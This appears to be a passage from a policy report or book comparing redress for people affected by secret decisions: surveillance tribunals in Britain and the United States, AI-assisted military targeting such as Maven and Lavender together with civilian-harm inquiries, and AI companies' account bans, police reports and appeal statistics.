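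Complaining to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal is free. Singh (2025), who had just stepped down as its president, explains in his lecture *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal* that complainants often need only set out what happened to the best of their knowledge or belief. The tribunal then investigates, and public authorities must hand over the documents it requires. It can also send inspectors without warning from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees surveillance. When one police force said it held nothing relevant, inspectors went to its offices, interviewed staff and searched the records. This largely solves the problem in *Clapper*, because the tribunal can find out for itself whether surveillance took place.

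The tribunal can appoint a lawyer, called counsel to the tribunal, for example when the complainant has no lawyer or cannot attend a closed hearing. Counsel can question witnesses in secret, suggest what the tribunal could disclose and point out arguable legal errors afterwards. Unlike a special advocate, counsel works for the tribunal and does not represent the complainant's interests.

The tribunal received fewer than 100 complaints in 2001 and over 400 in 2023, and Singh expected about 450 in 2025. Roughly a third are against the intelligence services, and the rest against the police, local councils and other public bodies. According to Police Spies Out of Lives, a campaign group that quotes the tribunal's report, fewer than 4% of complaints succeeded in each year from 2017 to 2021.

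That figure is a poor measure of how often agencies break the law. The tribunal dismisses the vast majority of complaints as "frivolous or vexatious", which is unsurprising when anyone can complain without evidence. If it dismisses four in five on those grounds, a 4% success rate overall would mean that about 20% of the rest succeed. It rejects others for missing the normal limit of one year after the conduct. The tribunal can extend that limit, and often should, since secrecy usually causes the delay.

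Many of the complainants who win already had some reason to suspect surveillance. Police in Northern Ireland arrested the journalists Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney in 2018 over a documentary about a massacre. The tribunal ruled in December 2024 that police had unlawfully spied on them to find their sources. In July 2026, it ordered the police and MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, to pay damages to the former BBC journalist Vincent Kearney, according to Computer Weekly's *MI5 and PSNI ordered to pay damages to BBC journalist Vincent Kearney* (2026). The Irish Times' *MI5 and PSNI to pay damages to ex-BBC editor Vincent Kearney* (2026) reported that the police and MI5 had repeatedly tried to identify his sources and that the unlawful surveillance spanned ten years.

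People who win a surveillance complaint may still have to pay their own legal costs. The police disclosed material to McCaffrey and Birney late and incompletely, but the tribunal held that it had no power to make anyone pay legal costs. The two journalists also lost in the Court of Appeal, according to The Detail's *Journalists subject to unlawful surveillance denied legal costs* (2026).

People who do not suspect they were watched depend mainly on the Commissioner finding a mistake and telling them. The law requires the Commissioner to tell them only if the error is serious and disclosure is in the public interest. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reports just under 360,000 authorizations to use surveillance powers in 2023, and the judges who review applications refused few.

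### A false statement about an informant

The tribunal can compel agencies to give it documents, but it still depends on their honesty. A woman known as Beth complained that MI5 had failed to protect her from an abusive partner, X, who she said was an MI5 informant. MI5 would neither confirm nor deny that he was. In June 2024 the tribunal accepted this position, partly because MI5 said it had consistently given the same answer, including to the BBC.

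That was false. MI5's head of communications had told a BBC journalist in 2020 that X was an informant. Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Beth v Security Service* (2025) traces how each safeguard missed it:

- The Commissioner's inspectors had spotted the disclosure and called it "extraordinary" in a draft report, but MI5 persuaded them to revise the report.
- Counsel to the tribunal saw the correspondence but felt unable to go behind the inspectors' final conclusion.
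- Beth's lawyers could have pursued the point, but they were not allowed to see the material.

The truth came out because the journalist had kept notes and recordings. MI5 then admitted publicly that X had been an informant. The tribunal had accepted that the policy of neither confirming nor denying depended on "absolute consistency", but MI5 turned out to have at least two written policies on when to make exceptions.

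### An American court for Europeans

The Data Protection Review Court in the United States hears complaints from people who have no proof that they were watched, but Americans cannot use it. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement that let companies send personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no independent body there to complain to about surveillance. President Biden responded with an executive order in 2022, and the Attorney General set up the review court inside the Justice Department.

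Complainants write to the privacy regulator in their own country. They do not have to show that anyone collected their data. According to the complaint form from the EDPB (2026), the board of European regulators, the regulator checks the complaint and forwards it through the board to Washington. There, the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence, investigates and can order a remedy.

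The complainant then has 60 days to ask for a review. According to the US Department of Justice's *DPRC Resources*, three judges decide each case, and the presiding judge picks a special advocate, who can read the investigator's file. The advocate can put written questions to a complainant who asked for the review, but Justice Department staff check them first with the intelligence agencies. An agency under investigation may therefore see the advocate's questions.

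Everyone who completes the process receives the same statement, that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or led to a decision "requiring appropriate remediation". If an agency collected someone's data illegally, the data may be deleted without that person ever knowing.

| | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Data Protection Review Court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can complain | Anyone who believes a British authority has watched them unlawfully | People in the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, about data sent to the United States |
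| Who investigates | The tribunal, with the Commissioner's inspectors | An intelligence official, whose decision the judges review |
| Who argues for the complainant | Their own lawyer in open hearings; counsel to the tribunal may test the secret evidence | A special advocate |
| What a winner hears | That they won, normally with the findings of fact | The same sentence as everyone else |
| Complaints | About 450 expected in 2025 | One by November 2025 |
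| Success rate | Under 4% a year, 2017 to 2021 | None published |

The American process has received almost no complaints. The oversight board reported no qualifying complaints as of early November 2024, according to DataGuidance. The first arrived before the end of that year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A year later it was still the only one and had not been decided, according to MLex's *US civil liberties board to review data-framework redress after complaint decision* (2025). Publishing a success rate based on one complaint would be awkward, because it would reveal the result to the complainant.

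Americans who suspect they were watched must go to a federal court and show standing. Portside calls this a Catch-22 because they cannot prove surveillance that they do not know took place.

### The ruling in *Latombe*

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new Data Privacy Framework. Latombe sits on the board of the French privacy regulator but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued, among other things, that the review court was not independent of the American government.

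The General Court dismissed Latombe's case on September 3, 2025. It relied on the rules that protect the judges, whom the Attorney General can remove only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. It judged the arrangement as it stood in July 2023, when the European Commission approved it, so later events in Washington could not help him. The Commission must keep monitoring the arrangement and can suspend it if the protections weaken.

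Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025), and no decision appears to have followed. The Court struck down both earlier arrangements (Euronews, 2025). Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, calls the current arrangement politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

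### An overseer with one member

By the time of the ruling, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had already lost its quorum. It normally has five members from both parties and needs three to conduct official business. President Trump pushed out its three Democrats in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams. A federal judge ruled that May that he had removed two of them unlawfully, but an appeals court soon put that decision on hold.

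The board matters to redress because the government consults it on the choice of judges and special advocates, and because it agreed to review the complaints process every year, including whether agencies obey the decisions. Complainants all get the same answer, so outsiders cannot tell whether the court examines complaints carefully or never opens the files. The board's review would have been the best public evidence of how carefully the court works.

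Staff can still write reports under rules the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 they published one on Section 702 that largely praised the program. Nextgov reports that FBI searches for Americans' information fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and that the staff worried the drop might cause agents to miss threats. The worry may be justified, but a full board would have included members inclined to question it. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one person.

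The review court is also easy to weaken without firing a judge. The Attorney General appoints the judges for four-year terms, and the first took up their posts in late 2023. If nobody replaces them in 2027, complaints will be delayed, as petitions to the UN Ombudsperson are during a vacancy. The court was created by an executive order and a regulation, which a president and an attorney general can withdraw without Congress.

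Britain's tribunal is more secure than the US review court because it was created by an act of Parliament, and a member can be removed early only if both Houses ask the King to do so. It still gets its money and staff from the Home Office. The United States could give its court some of the same protection by establishing it in statute and letting judges stay until their successors arrive. For now, Europeans have some outside leverage because the European Commission can cut off the data arrangement, but it will be reluctant to do so because that would also hurt European companies.

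### What an unexplained answer is worth

The case for neither confirming nor denying is strongest for people currently under surveillance, because a gang could find out which of its members were being watched by having them complain, as it could with the watchlist. Refusing to answer only when the true answer is yes would not work, because the refusal would reveal the surveillance.

People can still learn something from the British reply. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes* explains that "no determination" means either that nobody watched the person or that the surveillance was lawful. Suppose the tribunal investigates 1,000 complaints. Agencies watched 100 of these people lawfully and 50 unlawfully, and the tribunal identifies 40 of the unlawful cases. The other 960 people get "no determination". Their chance of having been watched unlawfully falls from 5% to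 about 1%, but their chance of having been watched at all falls only from 15% to about 11%. The reply therefore reveals little to a suspect but gives an innocent person some reassurance. The American process leaves both chances unchanged.

Britain lets the 40 people who won their complaints know that someone watched them. It has kept this policy for years, which suggests that it can tolerate the disclosure. The American government could reply that its complainants are foreigners abroad, and that confirming a violation might reveal which networks it can reach. That is a stronger reason to withhold the details than to withhold the result from everyone.

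Complainants cannot usefully contest either reply. Since the end of 2018 they have been able to appeal the British tribunal's decisions on points of law, but Singh knew of only one case that had reached the Court of Appeal in England by November 2025. Someone given no reasons can hardly identify a legal error, and a factual error like the one in Beth's case is not a ground of appeal.

The need for secrecy usually fades, and Germany's rule of telling people once disclosure is safe takes account of that. The American order has a weaker version of this rule. By October 2027, and at least every five years after that, the Commerce Department must ask the agencies whether they have declassified anything about a complaint, and tell the complainant if they have. But the order sets no deadline for the agencies to declassify anything.

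## AI-assisted military targeting

An army seldom warns a person it plans to kill, because the person would hide or strike first. A government can return frozen money or take a name off a list, but it cannot undo a death, and a mistaken strike may kill the only person who could have explained the mistake.

In October 2019, three Syrian farm workers were driving home from an olive press through the village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and the people watching missed the workers' vehicle. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program, detected the vehicle, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed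 two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so Barakat could not have raised it. As far as anyone outside the military knows, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Somebody still had to decide that the men in it were a threat, and Barakat could have disputed that decision.

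### Where people check the software

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes Maven's two main parts. Computer-vision models, trained on large amounts of drone and satellite imagery, pick out objects and possible targets. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, shows their output on one screen with radar, text reports and other data. Other systems score people instead of spotting objects.

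In all of these systems the software nominates a target and people are supposed to decide. Armies differ in the details, but the human checks usually come in this order:

- an analyst confirms that the person or place is what the software suggests;
- a lawyer advises whether the target is lawful, and staff estimate how many civilians the attack would harm;
- a commander approves or refuses;
- the people carrying out the strike call it off if the facts have changed;
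- someone assesses afterwards what the strike hit.

The analyst's check matters most, because the later reviewers mostly work from the file the analyst passes on. If the file describes a man as a militant, the lawyer will consider whether the army may attack a militant at that place and time, but is unlikely to ask whether the man just bought his phone second-hand from a militant.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. His article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) repeated the main claims but could not verify them. The army disputed the account in a statement to the *Guardian* but, as Nover points out in *Israel’s lethal AI*, did not deny that the system existed.

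| | What the unnamed officers said | What the army said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Lavender does | Scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble known militants | It is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and the army does not use AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| People marked | As many as 37,000 at one point | No figure, and the database is not a list of people it may attack |
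| Human review | Often about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Errors | About 10% of those marked | No figure |

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a database that cross-checks intelligence could also produce a score. The disagreement about human review is harder to resolve, and outsiders cannot do so without the army's records.

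According to Abraham, the 10% figure came from a random audit in which officers checked several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the system. Michigan's unemployment agency never carried out this kind of audit, but the army used its audit to justify checking each case less. The officers compared Lavender's output with the army's own intelligence, so they would have missed any mistake that both shared. The result also held only for the cutoff score they tested. Abraham's sources said the cutoff changed, and a lower one would have brought in more people who were wrongly marked.

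If the error rate was 10% across all 37,000 people the system marked, it marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. Abraham's sources said these included police and civil defense workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Checking that a target is a man catches almost none of these mistakes. Many of the people wrongly marked could easily have explained the mistake themselves.

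A longer review would have been feasible. Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working eight-hour days would need about 46 days. They would still be reading the army's file, but they would have time to look up who owned a phone and when.

A 90% accuracy rate also leaves out anyone killed alongside the person marked. According to The Conversation, Abraham's magazine, +972, reported on two related systems. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? alerted the army when a marked person came home, often to their family. If an army bombs 100 homes, correctly identifies 90 of the targets, and kills four relatives or neighbors along with each target, 410 of the 500 dead, or 82%, are not militants.

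### Somalia and Iran

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The best available comparison comes from Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. It uses counts by Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from Shabibi's article.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
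| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the extra deaths. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which leaves about 19 deaths unexplained. Maven may have contributed to these, but President Trump had also relaxed the rules for part of Somalia in 2017, shortly before the software arrived. The data don't support the claim that AI made targeting safer, but they also can't show that it made targeting more dangerous.

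Maven has since become standard equipment. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters figure that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran in 2026. One strike on February 28, the first day of the war, hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from Senator Reed's office, puts the total at 175 or more.

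Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said publicly that the United States does not target civilians and would investigate. The military opened an inquiry in March but had released no results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the unreleased review. They blamed outdated intelligence and imagery, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. In October, Bloomberg reported that the findings would not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

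Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but nobody had properly updated the military's record of it. An old record can mislead people as easily as it misleads software. The United States attributes its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to out-of-date maps. Software speeds up targeting, so analysts have less time to notice that a record is old, as critics argued at a Washington hearing in September, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

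Nobody suspected the children of anything, and their parents could not have known that an American database was wrong about the site. But unlike the errors involving second-hand phones, this one could be found without private knowledge. A system could block the nomination of any building until someone had compared its record with a recent image.

### What the law of war asks of the attacker

The law of war puts duties on the attacker instead of giving the target a hearing. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, states these duties most fully. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined it, though both accept many of its rules as binding custom.

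Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Under the treaty, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing methods that reduce harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

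Under the rule of precaution, an attacker must give "effective advance warning" of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. This warning is similar to notice, but its purpose is to let bystanders leave, and no reply is expected. A family that knows there are no weapons in its house can flee but has nobody to report this to.

Whether a 20-second review meets the duty of precaution depends on what else was feasible. A soldier under fire may have less than 20 seconds. When a person's name has been in a database for weeks, a longer check is usually feasible, so such a brief review would be hard to defend if Abraham's sources are right.

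### Hamdi, al-Aulaqi and Kareem

American courts have considered cases in which the government had captured someone, planned to kill them, or had already killed them. Detainees have had the most success.

Yaser Hamdi was an American citizen whom Afghan fighters captured in 2001 and handed to U.S. forces. The government held him without charge as an enemy combatant and defended this with a short statement by an official who had not been present at the capture. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he must have a chance to contest his detention. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, applied the *Mathews* factors and concluded that a citizen in Hamdi's position must receive notice of the factual basis for the detention and a fair opportunity to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. The government could use hearsay, and the court could presume its evidence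 correct until Hamdi rebutted it.

O'Connor added that "initial captures on the battlefield need not receive the process". Under her rule, the duty begins when the government decides to keep holding someone, so a person whom the army kills instead of capturing never gets a hearing. Hamdi did not get one either, because the government sent him to Saudi Arabia that October in a deal under which he gave up his citizenship.

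Anwar al-Aulaqi was an American preacher in Yemen whom officials accused of planning attacks for Al-Qaida. After news reports that he was on a list of people to kill, his father, Nasser, sued. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), Judge John Bates dismissed the case. A relative can sue for someone who cannot reach a court, but Bates thought Anwar could have come forward peacefully and saw no sign that he wanted to use American courts. Bates also held that judges could not decide whether Anwar was a military threat.

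Bates admitted that the result was strange, because the government needed a judge's approval to tap the phone of an American overseas but not to kill him. His reasoning was also hard on the son, who would have had to leave hiding and trust the government he believed was trying to kill him. But if courts let any relative sue, they might hear cases that the person did not want brought. Kenneth Mullane's appointment as guardian avoided that problem because a court chose him and the beneficiaries all wanted the same thing.

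A drone strike killed Anwar al-Aulaqi and Samir Khan, both Americans, in September 2011, 13 months after al-Aulaqi's father sued. Two weeks later another strike killed al-Aulaqi's 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman. The government said it had not specifically targeted Khan or Abdulrahman.

The families sued senior officials for damages. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the government's argument that courts could not hear the case. She found the claim on Anwar's behalf plausible, since the government had killed him deliberately and without a hearing, but dismissed it because Congress had provided no right to damages and she thought judges should not create one for wartime decisions. The claims for Khan and Abdulrahman were weaker and failed at an earlier step. The government had not meant to kill them, so officials had at most been careless, and carelessness does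 not violate due process.

Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria, sued the US government over his own suspected targeting. He said that five strikes had narrowly missed him in 2016 and concluded that he was on the US kill list. Judge Rosemary Collyer let his case proceed in 2018, then dismissed it when the government invoked state secrets. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that he lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him, though few people could have better evidence without a leak.

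### Whether a planned strike needs an outside reviewer

Soldiers cannot stop a battle to hold hearings, and a warning would let the enemy escape or prepare. The law also lets an army attack people because they are enemy fighters, without proving that they did anything wrong, so a strike is not a punishment that needs a trial. Judges know little about military threats. Attorney General Eric Holder argued in 2012 that careful review inside the executive branch could satisfy the Constitution because due process and judicial process "are not one and the same".

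This argument relies on urgency, but a planned strike on a named person may not be urgent. Officials had at least 13 months to show the file on al-Aulaqi to someone outside the chain of command. The reviewer would not have needed to tell al-Aulaqi anything. They could have checked his identity, the evidence that he was a fighter and whether he could be captured, and left the timing of the strike to commanders.

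In *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), Israel's Supreme Court allowed the army to target people taking a direct part in hostilities. But it required well-founded information about each person and prohibited killing them if a less harmful method, such as arrest, was available. The court also required a thorough, independent investigation after each strike into whether the army had identified the right person. Because this investigation follows the strike, the objection about urgency does not apply to it, but it cannot help anyone the strike killed.

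A court that approved names in advance would, like the surveillance court, usually hear only the government. Jeh Johnson, a former Pentagon general counsel, warned in 2013 that judges would be reluctant to issue what amounted to death warrants without hearing the other side. The court's approval could also make weak evidence look stronger. A special advocate who argued against each listing would reduce these problems, but could not ask the listed person about the evidence.

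Systems like Lavender make it harder to distinguish targeting named individuals from fighting an enemy force. Armies used to compile individual files on relatively few people and fight the rest of the enemy in combat. If the reports are right, Lavender put tens of thousands of named people in a database, and the army gave them the same level of review it would give strangers in a firefight. Outside review of every name would be slow, but a reviewer could examine a random sample of new names each week, weighted toward scores near the cutoff, and suspend the system if too many were wrong.

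### Checks before a strike

| Substitute for a hearing | What it can catch | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal review | A target that would be unlawful on the facts in the file | The lawyer usually takes those facts as given |
| Near-certainty standard | Weak identifications and civilians nearby | A president can drop it |
| Challenge team | Old records and innocent explanations | Commanders can overrule it or cut its staff |
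| Inquiry afterwards | Almost any error, if investigators talk to witnesses | The military judges itself, after the harm |
| Payment | None, but it helps survivors | Commanders decide whether to pay |

From 2013 the United States applied a near-certainty standard to drone strikes outside active war zones, which required commanders to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The standard protected people who knew nothing about it, but it depended on how officials judged their own certainty. Trump's first administration relaxed it in some places, including part of Somalia. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that his second administration lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and widened the categories of targets.

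A challenge team, or red team, looks for reasons why a strike would be a mistake. The need for one became clear in August 2021, when an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed Zemari Ahmadi's car for hours and mistaken his ordinary errands for preparations to bomb the airport. Ahmadi worked for an American aid group. The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists found security camera footage from his workplace that showed him loading water containers. A red team is meant to counter the analysts' error, which was to keep fitting new facts to their first suspicion.

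The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm made red teams part of targeting. The Army reopened a training school for them in 2023 (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2026). Like a special advocate with no client, a red team can't supply facts that only the target knows.

### Inquiries and payments

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* describes what happens to a claim like Barakat's. Anyone can report harm. Staff look for the date, time and place, then try to match them to an American operation. If they find no match, the claim can end there. Otherwise, a unit that was not directly involved decides whether the strike more likely than not hurt civilians. The commander can send the report back or order another assessment.

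Claimants seldom know which country's aircraft hit them, so the matching step relies heavily on the military's own records. Successful claims were rare in the war against the Islamic State. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) covers 1,311 of the military's assessments. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, about one in six, and made fewer than a dozen condolence payments. Investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

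Of six reports of harm in 2025, Africa Command accepted one, rejected two and left three open. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, accepted three incidents in Yemen and was still assessing 15 others in February 2026. The Pentagon said the three Yemen strikes killed 153 people and injured 243. Researchers at Brown University counted 208 civilian deaths in Yemen during Trump's second term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the Pentagon had acknowledged about three-quarters of them.

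Persistent requests from outside groups can get a strike reinvestigated. In 2025, US Africa Command reopened its investigation of a 2018 strike in Somalia after civil society groups sent it new information. The command had already admitted that the strike killed a woman and a child. Investigators reviewed the footage again using new methods, interviewed more people and found that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

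The Pentagon's count of civilian deaths leaves out people who lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities, so the allegation behind a strike affects whether a death can count as an error. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the 2025 total includes none of the people killed in American attacks on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. The government describes its targets there as "narco-terrorists". An innocent passenger would not appear in the figures unless someone first proved that the label was wrong.

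Payment is not automatic even when the military admits the harm. American payments are *ex gratia*, meaning voluntary and without admission of fault. The Pentagon decided that payment was "not appropriate" for any of the three Yemen strikes and gave no reason. It has often reported few or no payments in a year although Congress had set aside millions of dollars, according to *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026).

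Other governments have paid more readily. Britain awarded £32 million in more than 6,600 cases in Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of about £4,800. In 2026 the Dutch defense ministry disclosed that it had offered an apology and compensation over a strike on a university building in Mosul a decade earlier. The United States has also paid for some of its worst mistakes. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes*, using a new and highly automated air defense system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. After eight years of litigation brought by Iran, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. A family whose government can't or won't sue has to rely on the discretion of the military that killed their relative.

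### American civilian harm programs in 2026

The 2022 plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025, the military had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Then the Army and a senior Pentagon official proposed cutting or ending the program. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but many offices stopped work anyway. The Army halted red team training and stopped funding a database of civilian harm. The inspector general found that none of the objectives was complete when the schedule ended.

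ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the program's staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. Central Command had 16 people and said it needed at least nine, but it had one when the war with Iran began. Its leaders had warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Understaffing may have contributed to the Minab strike, as Bloomberg's sources said, but nobody outside the inquiry can tell how much.

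The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that officials have kept the center from investigating major incidents such as Minab, and that the center has developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. An assistant could help with the backlog by sorting reports and matching them to strikes. It would probably reject valid claims if it relied on the records that misled the targeting software, so it would need photographs, hospital lists and testimony from outside the military.

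Federal law still requires the center and a policy on civilian casualties. The inspector general found that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own policy and recommended a plan to fix this, but the Pentagon did not agree that it needed one. In September the United States was absent from a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had helped found the group that met, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

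The program may partly recover. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, about 35% of the original staff, and the commanders who had opposed the cuts supported him. Hudson argues for a stricter rule, under which grave civilian harm would trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. It would be hard to persuade a military at war to pause every strike, but the pause could apply only to the step that failed. After Minab, that would have meant rechecking the age of every record behind a planned target before using it again.

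## AI developers that ban users or report them to the police

Companies that run chatbots close millions of accounts a year because they think the users have broken their rules. Unlike most people on a watchlist, banned users find out about the decision when they next try to log in. Companies also report some users to the police, and those users may hear nothing until an officer contacts them. People who are only mentioned in someone else's conversation may never learn that a company made a decision about them.

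### From a flagged message to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT users who seem violent. Software scans conversations, using tools ranging from blocklists to AI models that reason about the text. Trained reviewers then read the flagged text and the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a fuller investigation. If OpenAI finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, it tells the police. Banned users can appeal.

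Some enforcement can happen without a human reviewer. In a filing for 2024 under European law, OpenAI said that software tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, and that repeated misuse can get an account closed.

Anthropic uses versions of its own model, Claude, to look for violations, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from a country where the company does not offer its service among the grounds for a ban, so a banned user is not always accused of doing harm.

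American law treats child abuse and violence differently. A company that finds apparent child sexual abuse images must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The company does not have to look for such images, but OpenAI and Anthropic both do. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, and Anthropic made 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from comparing uploads with a database of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that assesses images not in the database, which is harder because the software has to work out what a new picture shows.

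Companies mostly use their own judgment in handling threats of violence. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two conversations to police within six weeks without having published a threshold for either. One user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a woman in Florida faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

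### How many bans Anthropic reverses

Anthropic publishes its bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The percentages in the table are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
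| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Until the end of 2025, Anthropic reversed about one appeal in 30. In the first half of 2026, it banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed more than one appeal in 10, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These totals are consistent with the software becoming less accurate, one faulty rule banning thousands of people at once, or reviewers becoming more generous.

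They also leave the number of wrong bans very uncertain. It could be anywhere from 42,000, if the reversed bans were the only mistakes, to about 1.2 million, if people who did not appeal were as likely to have a good case as those who did. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but some of them will have opened another account or moved to a rival chatbot instead.

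The counts also don't measure how many people lost an account. If spammers had opened 10 million of the banned accounts in bulk and never appealed, Anthropic would have reversed 3% of the remaining 1.4 million bans, eight times the share in the table.

Outside reviewers could estimate what share of bans were wrong by rereading a random sample of cases, as they could for the No Fly List. The Rite Aid order required accuracy testing for face matching. Outside review would also add some independence, because Anthropic's Safeguards team both designs the detection and considers the appeals.

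OpenAI's transparency page gives no counts of bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions in its European reporting, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so its suspension figures can't be compared with Anthropic's ban figures.

### A father's photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed an infection in his young son's groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software flagged them, and Google disabled his account two days after he took them. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* in August 2022 and called him Mark.

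Mark lost his email, his contacts and years of family photos. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his number too. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason.

Mark did not know that Google had also reported him. The San Francisco police obtained the contents of his account with a warrant and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark found out in December 2021, when the police wrote to him. He sent Google the police report and appealed again, but Google kept the account closed and later told him that it would permanently delete it.

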